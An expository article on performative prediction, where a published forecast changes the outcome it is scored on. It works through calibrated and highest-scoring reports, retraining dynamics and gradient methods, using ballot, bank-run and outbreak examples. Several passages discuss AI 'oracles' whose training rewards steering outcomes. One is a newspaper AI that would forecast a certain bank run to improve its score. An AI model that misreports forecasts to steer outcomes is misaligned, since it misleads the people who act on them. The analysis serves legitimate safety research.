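# Performative prediction: how training shapes a model whose output changes the outcome it is scored on

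## When a prediction changes the outcome it is scored on

A prediction is performative if it changes the probability of the outcome it predicts once people see it or act on it. It is then scored against an outcome that it helped cause. Economists and sociologists began arguing about such predictions in the first half of the twentieth century, and machine-learning researchers have built a mathematical theory of them since 2020.

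A small example with invented numbers shows the trouble. Some event, say the passing of a local ballot measure, has probability 0.6 if nobody sees a forecast. Once a forecaster publishes a probability p, the chance becomes

q(p) = 0.45 + 0.3p.

Voters in this town like to join the likely winner, so each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of winning by three points. A published forecast of 0 lowers the chance to 0.45, a forecast of 1 raises it to 0.75, and a forecast of 0.5 leaves it at 0.6, the same as with no forecast. The number the forecaster publishes, p, is the *report*, and the resulting chance, q(p), is the *outcome response*.

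Suppose the forecaster knows that the measure has a 0.6 chance. Publishing 0.6 moves the chance to 0.63, so her forecast is three percentage points too low. If she corrects it to 0.63, the chance moves again, to 0.639.

### Credit, traffic and bank runs

A forecast can change the outcome without being public, as long as someone acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020), the founding paper of the field, describes a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate. The rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default even if the applicant never learns the score.

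People call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, though the phrase is a bit loose because the bank's prediction doesn't become accurate. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that the bank's model now underestimates the risk. They think the bank could perhaps fix this by predicting the risk of default at each interest rate. They also describe a reaction that is harder to fix, in which customers change their payment patterns to suit the model and so spoil the correlations it learned from.

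A prediction can also be self-defeating. A navigation system predicts that a side road is the fastest way home from a concert, enough drivers take it, and it jams. In the notation above, the coefficient on p would be negative. Sometimes people make a prediction in order to prevent the outcome, as when a school district predicts which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that it can help them.

Bank runs are self-fulfilling again, and they add a complication. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers deciding on the strength of the forecast whether to withdraw their money. They give the response the form

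q(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

In this example, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published. Publishing 0.3 makes the chance of a run about 0.25, and publishing 0.75 makes it about 0.77. Accuracy alone gives no reason to choose 0.1 over 0.9, though the depositors would presumably care which is published.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) traces the difference between traffic jams and bank runs to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" do the same. Drivers looking for an empty road are hermits, and nervous depositors are trackers.

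Early evidence of such effects in elections was thin. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967), a RAND Corporation paper, cites a literature review on polls and early broadcasts of returns that found no evidence of a large net effect on results and some evidence of several small ones. If that still holds, a slope of 0.3 is steep for a ballot measure. It keeps the arithmetic simple, though, and a credit score that sets the interest rate could plausibly have a bigger effect than a poll.

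### Scoring a forecast

A *loss* measures how wrong a forecast turned out to be, so lower is better. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the squared error, or Brier score, of a forecast probability p is (p − y)². A forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

Suppose first that the event has a fixed probability q, whatever anyone forecasts. The average loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

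(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only if she reports exactly q. The second is the unpredictability of the event itself, which she cannot change. If q = 0.6, her expected loss is 0.24 for an honest report of 0.6 and 0.25 for a report of 0.5 or 0.7.

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than q. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, whose negative is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the loss were the absolute difference between the report p and the outcome y, a forecaster with q = 0.6 would expect a loss of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 but only 0.40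 from reporting 1, and so would do best by claiming certainty.

All of this assumes that q stays put. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, earlier work on proper scoring rules took it for granted that predictions do not influence the events predicted. Put the outcome response in place of q and the average loss becomes

(p − q(p))² + q(p)(1 − q(p)).

Now the report changes both terms of the loss. In the ballot example, a report of 0.6 leads to a chance of 0.63 and an average loss of about 0.234. A report of 0.7 leads to a chance of 0.66, so it is off by four percentage points instead of three, but its average loss is only about 0.226. The loss is lower because the higher report made the event more likely, and an event with a 66 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 63 percent chance. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes *learning*,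 which lowers the loss by fitting the world as it is, from *steering*, which lowers it by changing the outcome.

So a good score no longer guarantees an accurate report, and accuracy has to be measured separately. The usual measure is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens 60 percent of the time when she reports 0.6, and likewise for every other number she reports. For a ballot measure, the frequency is taken over many imagined similar towns. The *calibration gap* is the report minus that frequency. In the example, it is −0.03 for a published 0.6 and +0.04 for a published 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that the gap matters in practice because a reader can't base a decision on a report without some idea of how far it is from the resulting probability.

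Even so, calibrated predictions can be nearly useless. In a place where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

### Can a public forecast be right?

The original question was whether a calibrated public forecast exists. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it generally does not, because any economic forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast false. Robert Merton's 1948 essay on self-fulfilling prophecies set off a wider literature among sociologists and philosophers.

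Two 1954 papers argued against the pessimists. Herbert Simon's was about elections, where voters may rally to the leader or to the underdog. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, was about prices. It separated *private* predictions, which nobody hears, from *public* ones, which can alter events, and asked when a public one could still come true.

In the ballot example, the difference q(p) − p between the resulting chance and the report is +0.45 at p = 0 and −0.25 at p = 1. If q has no jumps, the difference must be zero at some p in between, and that report is correct after publication. For one quantity, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once.

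Grunberg and Modigliani acknowledged in their conclusion, which Rochberg reprints, that a correct public prediction is possible *if* a correct private one is, and that they had not addressed whether a correct private one is possible. Palacio-Vera adds that the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe her, so the correct report might exist without anybody ever finding it. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) showed, for a model of exchange under uncertainty, that a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

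Without the no-jumps condition, an accurate forecast may not exist. Suppose a health office steps in whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak exceeds 0.5, and this cuts the chance from 0.8 to 0.2. Then every forecast up to 0.5 leads to a chance of 0.8 and every higher forecast leads to 0.2, so no forecast matches the chance it produces.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gets around this by letting the forecaster randomise. If the office's forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between reporting 0.50 and 0.51, the reports average 0.505 and outbreaks occur half the time. Someone who separated the 0.50 cases from the 0.51 cases would still find outbreaks in 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, so the theorem can only guarantee that the predictions pass a chosen collection of tests. It places no smoothness condition on the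 response, and the forecaster can find the predictions from data, in many cases as efficiently as in ordinary learning.

In the same paper, Perdomo also constructs cases in which a forecaster passes every such test yet explains none of the variation in outcomes. Fully meeting the 1954 standard is therefore not enough to make a forecast informative.

Machine learning researchers missed this debate for decades. Their standard method, supervised learning, fits a model to examples from a distribution that it treats as fixed, and Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) remark in *Introduction to Performative Prediction* that Morgenstern's argument can't even be stated in those terms. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) introduced a framework that can express it. The framework replaces the single response curve of the 1954 work with a *distribution map*, a function from the deployed model to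 the data that result from deploying it. It also differs from the 1954 work in that a model makes a separate prediction for each person, may be too simple to predict perfectly even when its predictions are kept private, and can influence people's recorded characteristics as well as their outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues also generally assume that the developer doesn't know the map and sees only the data that result from each deployment.

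### Training a forecaster

Under that last supposition, the question becomes where training leads, because a machine-learning model gets its report from training. Simon's forecaster could in principle find its report by solving an equation.

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. *Gradient descent* calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest model, the only parameter is the report p, and the slope of the loss (p − y)² with respect to p is 2(p − y). With p = 0.6 and a step size of 0.05, the report rises to 0.64 if the event happens and falls to 0.54 if it doesn't. If the event happens 60 percent of the time, the smaller, more frequent rises cancel the larger, rarer falls on average, and the report settles around 0.6. But if the report is published, the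 event happens 63 percent of the time when p = 0.6, so the rises outweigh the falls and the report drifts upward.

That calculation treated y as fixed. A developer could instead include the effect of p on the probability that y = 1, which would give a different slope and a different value of p where training settles.

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule, often randomised, for choosing an output in each situation. A *reward* is a number that the training algorithm tries to increase; for a forecaster it can be minus the squared error. The algorithm has the policy try various outputs and makes the ones that preceded high reward more likely. A *training episode* is one run of interaction whose total reward the algorithm credits to the outputs made within it. If the forecaster publishes on Monday and the town votes on Friday, it matters whether the episode ends on Monday night, before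 the vote, or on Saturday, after it.

Oesterheld and colleagues studied the problem with "oracle AI" in mind, a proposal from AI safety for a system that makes forecasts and does not autonomously pursue goals. If its training favoured steering outcomes, an oracle would do more than forecast, contrary to its designers' intent.

### The task

The steps below, taken in order, show what a forecaster trained by a given method will report about an event that responds to forecasts.

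1. Write down the outcome response. For the ballot measure it is a + bp with a = 0.45 and b = 0.3. In real cases this is often the part nobody has.
2. Find the two candidate reports. One is the calibrated report, where p = q(p). The other is the highest-scoring report, which has the lowest average loss once its own effect on the event counts. (The corresponding terms for models are *performatively stable* and *performatively optimal*.) If b = 0 they are the same number.
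3. Identify the training method. Gradient descent that takes outcomes as given, and reward-based training that tries reports and keeps what paid, can end up at different candidates in the same town with the same voters.
4. Add memory. The basic theory has the event respond only to the current forecast, but voters may remember last month's, and borrowers carry their debts forward.
5. Place the score in time: does the event resolve, and the score arrive, before the training episode ends?
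6. Check by measurement. Vary the published reports, record how often the event follows, and compare the frequencies with the response written down at the start.

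## Working out the calibrated report and the highest-scoring report

In the ballot example, the chance of the outcome depends on the report p through q(p) = 0.45 + 0.3p. A few lines of algebra give both the calibrated report, which matches the chance it produces, and the highest-scoring report, which has the lowest average loss. The same two ideas apply to a model with millions of parameters, but they need the more careful definitions that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020.

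### Definitions

The *distribution map* D takes a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. In the ballot example, θ is the report p, the data are whether the measure passes, and D(p) assigns probability 0.45 + 0.3p to passing. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map never changes, so deploying the same model in March and in October produces the same distribution.

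Without some restriction, a distribution map could do anything. Perdomo and colleagues therefore put a bound on its *sensitivity*. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of soil, this is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of soil moved times the distance it travels. For a single yes-or-no event, it is the difference between the two probabilities. The ballot map is 0.3-sensitive because raising the report by 0.1 raises the chance by 0.03. If ε is zero, the model has no influence on the outcome, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

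Now let R(θ, θ′) be the average loss of model θ′ on the data that result from deploying model θ. A developer can estimate this quantity without ever deploying θ′, by collecting data under θ and testing θ′ on them offline. A model's average loss on its own data, R(θ, θ), is its *performative risk*. Then:

- θ is *performatively stable* if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ, θ′) for every θ′.
- θ is *performatively optimal* if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ′) for every θ′.

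The definitions of stability and optimality differ by one symbol. A developer can test whether θ is stable by comparing all the models on the dataset that θ produced, but to test whether θ is optimal, she would have to compare each model on the dataset that model would produce.

For a single published probability, stable and calibrated mean the same thing, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. If the forecaster publishes p, the event has chance q(p). With that chance held fixed, the best report under a strictly proper score is q(p), so p is stable exactly when p = q(p), which is also the condition for calibration. The equivalence doesn't hold for every model. A model too simple to capture the differences between people can be stable, in the sense that no other model of its kind would do better on the data, and still be wrong about many of those people.

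### Solving the ballot example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin, and the ballot measure is a special case of this example. Each coin carries a mark X, which is either +1 or −1. The model reports a probability of heads of ½ + θX, and the true chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's natural lean and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. For a coin marked +1, the report is p = ½ + θ, so the chance of heads is ½ + μ + ε(p − ½). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, this is 0.45 + 0.3p. Coins marked −1 are the mirror image and represent towns that lean against the measure. Perdomo and colleagues find a stable θ of μ/(1 − ε), here 0.143, and an optimal θ of μ/(1 − 2ε), here 0.25. The corresponding reports are 0.643 and 0.75.

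It is worth getting the same answers by hand, since the derivation shows where the gap comes from. Write the response as q = a + bp. The calibrated report solves p = a + bp, so

p = a/(1 − b) = 0.45/0.7 ≈ 0.643.

The measure then passes 64.3 percent of the time, as she forecast. Her calibration error is zero, and all of her average loss, 0.643 × 0.357 ≈ 0.2296, comes from the unpredictability of the vote.

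For the highest-scoring report, start from the average loss, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which multiplies out to p² − 2pq + q. Now differentiate with respect to p, remembering that q moves too:

slope of the loss = 2(p − q) + b(1 − 2p).

The first term is the slope that a forecaster would calculate if she assumed her report had no effect on the outcome. The second is the *influence term*. Her loss is (1 − p)² if the measure passes and p² if it fails, so passing rather than failing changes her loss by 1 − 2p. Raising her report raises the probability of passing at the rate b. When her report is above one half, 1 − 2p is negative, so she gains from anything that helps the measure pass.

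At the calibrated report the first term is zero, but the influence term is 0.3 × (1 − 1.286) ≈ −0.086, so the loss is still falling as she goes higher. It stops falling when the two terms cancel, which happens when

p − q = b(p − ½).

Solving for p gives (a − b/2)/(1 − 2b) = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The measure then passes 67.5 percent of the time, so she has overstated its chances by 7.5 percentage points. This error adds 0.075², or 0.0056, to her expected score, while the part due to the unpredictability of the vote falls from 0.2296 to 0.2194. The total is 0.2250, about 2 percent better than the 0.2296 she would get from the calibrated report. That improvement seems too small to justify the overstatement for anyone who reads the forecast.

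Since p − q = b(p − ½), the two reports coincide only if forecasts have no influence (b = 0) or the report is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general version: if a smooth response is drawn at random from a broad class, then with probability one no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both calibrated and highest-scoring. They also show that no strictly proper score always avoids the problem. Their argument starts from the case where every forecast is calibrated, so that q(p) = p. A forecaster then scores better at 0.9 than at 0.6, because events with a 90 percent chance are easier to predict. If the response changes slightly, to q = 0.6 + 0.95(p − 0.6), only 0.6 is calibrated. But a report of 0.9 leads to a chance of 0.885 and an average loss of about 0.10, against 0.24 for the calibrated report.

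The gap between the two reports grows faster than the influence does. In the table, only the slope changes, and a forecast of 0.5 always gives a chance of 0.6, as in the ballot example.

| Slope b | Calibrated report | Highest-scoring report | Chance of the event at the highest-scoring report | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.581 | −0.019 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
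| 0.1 | 0.611 | 0.625 | 0.613 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.033 |
| 0.3 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

At a slope of 0.4 the best-scoring forecaster announces that the measure is certain to pass, and it fails one time in five.

### When forecasts defeat themselves

The first row of the table is a self-defeating forecast. A health service publishes the chance of an outbreak, people take precautions in proportion to the warning, and the response is q(p) = 0.75 − 0.3p. The calibrated report is 0.75/1.3 ≈ 0.577. The highest-scoring report is 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625, after which an outbreak happens 58.1 percent of the time. The best-scoring forecaster therefore understates the risk. People take fewer precautions, so outbreaks become slightly more common, which makes them slightly more predictable because the chance was already above one half.

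This lowers her average loss only from 0.2441 to 0.2438, but across a thousand such regions it would mean about four extra outbreaks.

If the outbreak is unlikely to begin with, she over-warns instead, because the extra precautions make it even less likely. With q(p) = 0.45 − 0.3p, the calibrated report is 0.346 and the highest-scoring report is 0.375, after which an outbreak happens about 33.8 percent of the time. In both cases, the sign of b(p − ½) determines the direction of the error. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) state in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* that, for linear responses, the highest-scoring report is biased towards 0 or 1 when forecasts are self-fulfilling and towards one half when they are self-defeating.

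### How far apart can the two reports be?

Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. It needs three assumptions: the map is ε-sensitive, the loss changes by at most L when the data change by one unit, and the loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a certain parabola, so that moving a distance d away from its lowest point costs at least (γ/2)d². Then every stable model and every optimal model lie within

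2Lε/γ

of each other, even if there are several of each.

On the data that the stable model produces, the stable model has the lowest loss, so the loss of an optimal model at distance d is at least (γ/2)d² higher. But on the data that the optimal model produces, its loss is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Switching from the stable model's data to its own must therefore lower the optimal model's loss by at least (γ/2)d². The two datasets are at most εd apart, so the switch can lower the loss by at most Lεd. Hence (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and d is at most 2Lε/γ.

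In the ballot example, γ is 2 because (p − y)² has second derivative 2, and L is 1 because (1 − p)² and p² never differ by more than 1. With ε = 0.3, the bound is 0.3 and the true distance is 0.107, so the bound is loose but informative. In the bank run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the slope of the response reaches about 1.25. The same formula then gives a bound of 1.25, which is uninformative because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

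The logarithmic score violates the second assumption, because the loss for a confident wrong forecast has no upper limit. Even if the forecaster may only report numbers from 0.01 to 0.99, the formula gives a bound of about 2.7, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Yet the actual distance is smaller than under squared error, since the highest-scoring report for the ballot measure is about 0.726 under the logarithmic score. So a useless bound doesn't show that the reports are far apart. Perdomo and colleagues note that a developer can shrink the bound by adding a quadratic penalty to the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues object that a score with such a penalty is no longer proper, so it would reward misreporting even of events that no forecast can affect.

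Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, are sceptical about relying on stable and optimal models being close. They argue that the assumption of a small effect often fails in real applications, and that a stable model may then be a poor substitute for an optimal one. But an optimal model can be hard to find. Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative risk can be concave even when the loss is strongly convex and the sensitivity is low enough for repeated retraining to converge.

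In the ballot example, the coefficient of p² in the average loss is 1 − 2b, which turns negative once b passes 0.5. If q = 0.2 + 0.6p, the only calibrated report is 0.5, and its average loss of 0.25 is the highest of any report. The forecaster would do better by reporting 0 or 1, where the loss is 0.20, and she has no reason to choose one over the other. A gradient method that starts near 0.5 would go to whichever end is downhill from its starting point.

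Cyffers and colleagues avoid the hill by restricting the direction of the effect instead of its size. They study classifiers whose deployment leads people in the unfavoured class to change their features, and they prove that the performative risk is convex if, roughly, deploying a more accurate classifier makes the classification problem harder. Similarly, in the one-number case, 1 − 2b is positive whenever b is negative, no matter how strongly people react.

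### No calibrated report, or three of them

Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler version of the earlier health-office example, where no forecast could be accurate. The event is certain to happen if the report is below one half, and it never happens otherwise. A forecaster who publishes 0 sees the event happen and switches to 1, then sees it fail to happen and switches back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. There is still a highest-scoring report, which is one half. The event then never happens, so the calibration gap is 0.5, but the average loss is 0.25 and every other report has a higher one.

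Perdomo points out that jumps in the outcome probability are common in practice. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. Pupils just under the threshold get help that pupils just over it don't, so the chance of graduating jumps at that point.

Without jumps, there can be too many calibrated reports. The bank run has three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. To see which of them repeated retraining would reach, suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow in many similar cases, publishes that frequency next time, and repeats the process. Starting from 0.3, the next forecasts are 0.246, 0.195 and 0.155, and they continue to fall towards 0.1. Starting from 0.55, the next forecast is 0.538, and later ones also fall towards 0.1. Starting from 0.65, the next forecast is 0.660,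 and later ones rise towards 0.9.

The slope of the response at each calibrated report explains the pattern. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, both below 1, so a small error near either report shrinks each round. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so an error grows, and the newspaper stays at 0.6 only if it starts exactly there. It ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above. The starting forecast therefore determines whether the bank is likely to fail, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

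The average losses tell a different story:

| Report | Chance of a run | Average loss | Under repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | attracts |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.240 | repels |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | attracts |
| 1.0 | 0.946 | 0.054 | not calibrated, so forecasts move to 0.9 |

Among calibrated reports, 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well. The best report of all is that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95 percent likely. The best report at the low end, about 0.03, does worse, with an average loss of 0.078. A newspaper AI that had learned to get the best possible score would therefore tell depositors that a run on their bank was certain, and a run would nearly always follow.

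### Calibrating anyway

Even when the response has jumps, a forecaster who randomises can pass the tests Perdomo chose. His 2025 paper also gives a method for finding these forecasts, which treats the world as an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. An algorithm that can cope with any such opponent can cope with any way people react to a forecast.

One algorithm that does this is called K29. Before each forecast, it calculates the sum of its past errors (outcome minus forecast) for each candidate report p, giving more weight to past forecasts that were close to p. It reports a p at which this sum is zero. If there is none, it reports 1 if the sum is positive at every p and 0 if the sum is negative at every p. Whatever the outcome, the new error can't push an accumulated error further in the same direction. For example, K29 reports 1 when the sum is positive, and the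 new error can't also be positive because the outcome can't be above 1. So the total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, and the average error shrinks.

After n rounds there are n forecasting rules, one from each round, and the final forecaster picks one at random for each prediction. Perdomo proves that its average error on each of a chosen set of tests falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. He assumes only that outcomes stay within a fixed range. He notes that the rate can't improve without further assumptions, because even the error in estimating a coin's bias shrinks no faster.

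He also shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a forecaster that passes tests built from a set of rival models is performatively stable relative to those rivals, meaning that none of them would have done better on the data the forecaster produced. Earlier convergence results for stability generally required a response without jumps.

A stable forecaster can still have nearly the highest loss possible. In Perdomo's example, the response adds 0.01 to every report up to one half and subtracts 0.01 from every report above it, so no single report is calibrated. A forecaster who tosses a coin between 0.5 and a number just above 0.5 can come as close as she likes to passing every continuous test. This calibrated forecaster's average loss is about 0.25, nearly the highest available. Had she always reported 0, the event would have happened one time in a hundred, and her loss would have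 been 0.01. Always reporting 1 would have given the same loss.

### Learning and steering

Perdomo concludes from this example that a good predictor should also steer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the incentive to steer as the thing to avoid. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a formula that helps to show what they disagree about. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a proposed replacement. Then

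R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

Learning lowers the first term, which is the new model's loss on the current data, while steering lowers the bracketed term, which is the change in that loss when the data shift in response to the model.

Suppose the ballot forecaster now publishes the calibrated 0.643 and considers switching to 0.75. On current data, where the measure passes 64.3 percent of the time, 0.75 has an average loss of 0.2411, which is 0.0115 higher than the loss at 0.643. But publishing 0.75 also moves the vote, which lowers the loss by 0.0161. The net improvement of 0.0046 comes entirely from steering the vote, since learning, the fit to current data, gets worse.

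The calibrated report also steers the vote. Suppose she currently publishes 0.6, so the measure passes 63 percent of the time, and then switches to 0.643. Her average loss falls by 0.0044, of which only 0.0007 comes from fitting the current data better. The rest comes from the voters' response. Unlike the highest-scoring report, though, the calibrated report is chosen without regard to its effect on the vote. Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar reason for thinking that a forecaster that chooses this way could be safer: its choice among accurate forecasts depends on accidents such as the starting point and isn't optimised for any goal.

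Whether that is an improvement depends on what steering would have done. In Perdomo's example, the forecaster gets the same excellent score by making the event nearly certain or nearly impossible, so squared error doesn't show which is better for the people concerned. He recognises this, and notes that a developer can write a preference for particular outcomes into the loss. But the developer must then decide what the outcome should be, which many people would not want from a forecaster.

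Tsoy and colleagues studied how minimising the performative risk affects the chance of the event, using a model nearly identical to the ballot example. For self-fulfilling forecasts, that chance is a weighted average of the forecast and the uninfluenced chance, which is the chance the event would have had without the forecast's influence. They measure the *bias*, which is the calibration gap, and the *shift*, which is how far the chance ends up from the uninfluenced chance. An accurate forecast does not change the chance in their model, so the line 0.45 + 0.3p describes a town where the measure's uninfluenced chance is 0.643, not 0.6. They compare the highest-scoring forecaster with a naive one who reports the frequency she last observed.

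With the ballot numbers, the naive forecaster reports 0.643 and has zero bias and zero shift, while the highest-scoring forecaster has a bias of 0.075 and a shift of 0.032. The comparison reverses for the self-defeating line 0.75 − 0.3p. The naive forecaster again reports 0.643, but the chance falls to 0.557, so her bias and shift are both about 0.086 in size. The highest-scoring forecaster reports 0.5625 and the chance becomes 0.581, which is a bias of 0.019 and a shift of 0.062. When forecasts are self-defeating, then, accounting for influence produces less bias and less shift than ignoring it, at least in a single round. A forecaster who aimed for calibration would have no bias, but her shift would be 0.066, slightly larger than the highest-scoring forecaster's.

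Tsoy and colleagues describe a drug company that estimates how often its drug works, where optimistic estimates strengthen the placebo effect. If the drug works more often than not, a company that minimises its performative risk will exaggerate how often it works. More patients recover, but doctors find it harder to tell which drug is best. In their traffic example, drivers choose between two roads and avoid whichever one the forecast says is busy. If the forecasts update faster than drivers adapt and the drivers react strongly, traffic swings back and forth between the roads.

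A forecast that updates quickly may be scored before anyone reacts to it. In a single round, the forecaster then can't gain from influence, and her best report is the current chance, 0.643. With two rounds, she can gain by shading her first report. If the second round counts for 0.9 of the first and the response has strength 0.3, the formula of Tsoy and colleagues gives a first report of about 0.685. This worsens her first-round score but raises the chance to 0.655 by the second round, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Her second report is then accurate. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the bias never goes away.

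All of these results assume that the forecaster knows how the chance of the outcome responds to her report. The authors also tested cases in which she doesn't. When she has only a small sample from which to estimate the original chance, the naive report sometimes does better than one that tries to account for influence, though this becomes rarer as the sample grows. In simulations where she had to learn the strength of the response by trial, her reports soon approached the theoretical optimum. The responses were all linear and the outcomes all yes-or-no, which the authors defend as a reasonable first approximation when influence is weak.

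Finding the highest-scoring report takes that extra information because data collected under one report are little help in predicting what would happen under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a developer can check for stability with the data she already has, by fitting a new model to them and seeing whether it does any better than the one in use. A forecaster who publishes 0.643 and sees the measure pass 64.3 percent of the time has passed that check, but her records don't show that 0.75 would score better. To find that out, she needs the slope b, which she can estimate only by publishing different numbers in similar towns or by knowing some other way how the voters will react.

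## Telling which of the two reports a training method reaches

Training settles where the slope the method calculates is zero, and different methods calculate different slopes. Two developers could therefore end up with forecasts of 0.643 and 0.75 for the same ballot.

The full slope of the average loss in the ballot example is 2(p − q) + b(1 − 2p). The first part is the *outcome-as-data gradient*, which treats the observed votes as fixed, as supervised learning does. The second part is the influence term.

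| Report p | Chance q | 2(p − q) | b(1 − 2p) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.630 | −0.060 | −0.060 | −0.120 |
| 0.643 | 0.643 | 0 | −0.086 | −0.086 |
| 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.080 | −0.120 | −0.040 |
| 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.150 | −0.150 | 0 |

A method that follows only the first part stops at 0.643, and one that follows the sum stops at 0.75. At 0.7, the first would lower the forecast and the second would raise it.

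A forecaster who has published 0.7 in many towns can get the first part by averaging 2(0.7 − y) over the results. The second part also requires b, which the forecaster can't learn from those results. Cyffers and colleagues prove that the slope splits into these two parts for any model whose deployment changes the data through a smooth, reversible transformation.

In some problems the stable report is also the optimal one. An example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) is an app that forecasts the travel time on a route. If it forecasts a quick trip, more drivers come and the trip takes longer. The forecast changes the travel time but not how predictable it is, so the influence term is proportional to the forecast's error and disappears when the error does. A yes-or-no event can't work this way, because its unpredictability,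 q(1 − q), changes with q.

### Repeated retraining

If the ballot forecaster starts at 0.6 and then publishes the latest observed frequency each round, as the newspaper did for bank runs, her reports are 0.6, 0.63, 0.639, 0.642 and so on, approaching 0.643. The remaining distance shrinks to three-tenths of its previous size each round, because q moves three-tenths as far as p. She responds to the voters' reaction only after it has happened, so her calculation never includes the influence term.

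Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β.

ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, γ is the strong convexity of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, and the ballot measure meets it with ε = 0.3.

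To see why the condition works, take two deployed models, θ and θ′, and let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that fit their data best. At G(θ′), the slope of the average loss on the θ′ data is zero. Now swap in the θ data. The two datasets are at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′ apart, so the swap changes the slope at G(θ′) by at most βε times that distance. But strong convexity means that the slope on the θ data rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from the lowest point, which is G(θ). Therefore

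distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ′.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so retraining converges on the same model wherever it starts. By the theorem's formula, six rounds are enough to take the ballot forecaster from 0.6 to within 0.001 of the stable report, though four are enough in practice.

For a single yes-or-no event with a straight-line response, the condition almost always holds. The chance has to stay between 0 and 1 for every report, so b must be between −1 and 1. Retraining fails to settle only when q = 1 − p, where the reports alternate between p and 1 − p forever. Curved responses can be steeper, as the bank run's is at 0.6.

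Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions is missing. Strong convexity matters even when the forecast has very little influence on the outcome. Their example uses a loss that is linear in the parameter, and the absolute error |p − y| behaves the same way. A forecaster who minimises absolute error reports 1 if the event happens more than half the time and 0 if it happens less often than that. Suppose the event has probability q = 0.55 − 0.1p when she publishes p. She publishes 0, the event happens 55 percent of the time, and she switches to 1. Then it happens 45 percent of the time and she switches back. Halving the slope wouldn't stop this if the probability still crossed one half.

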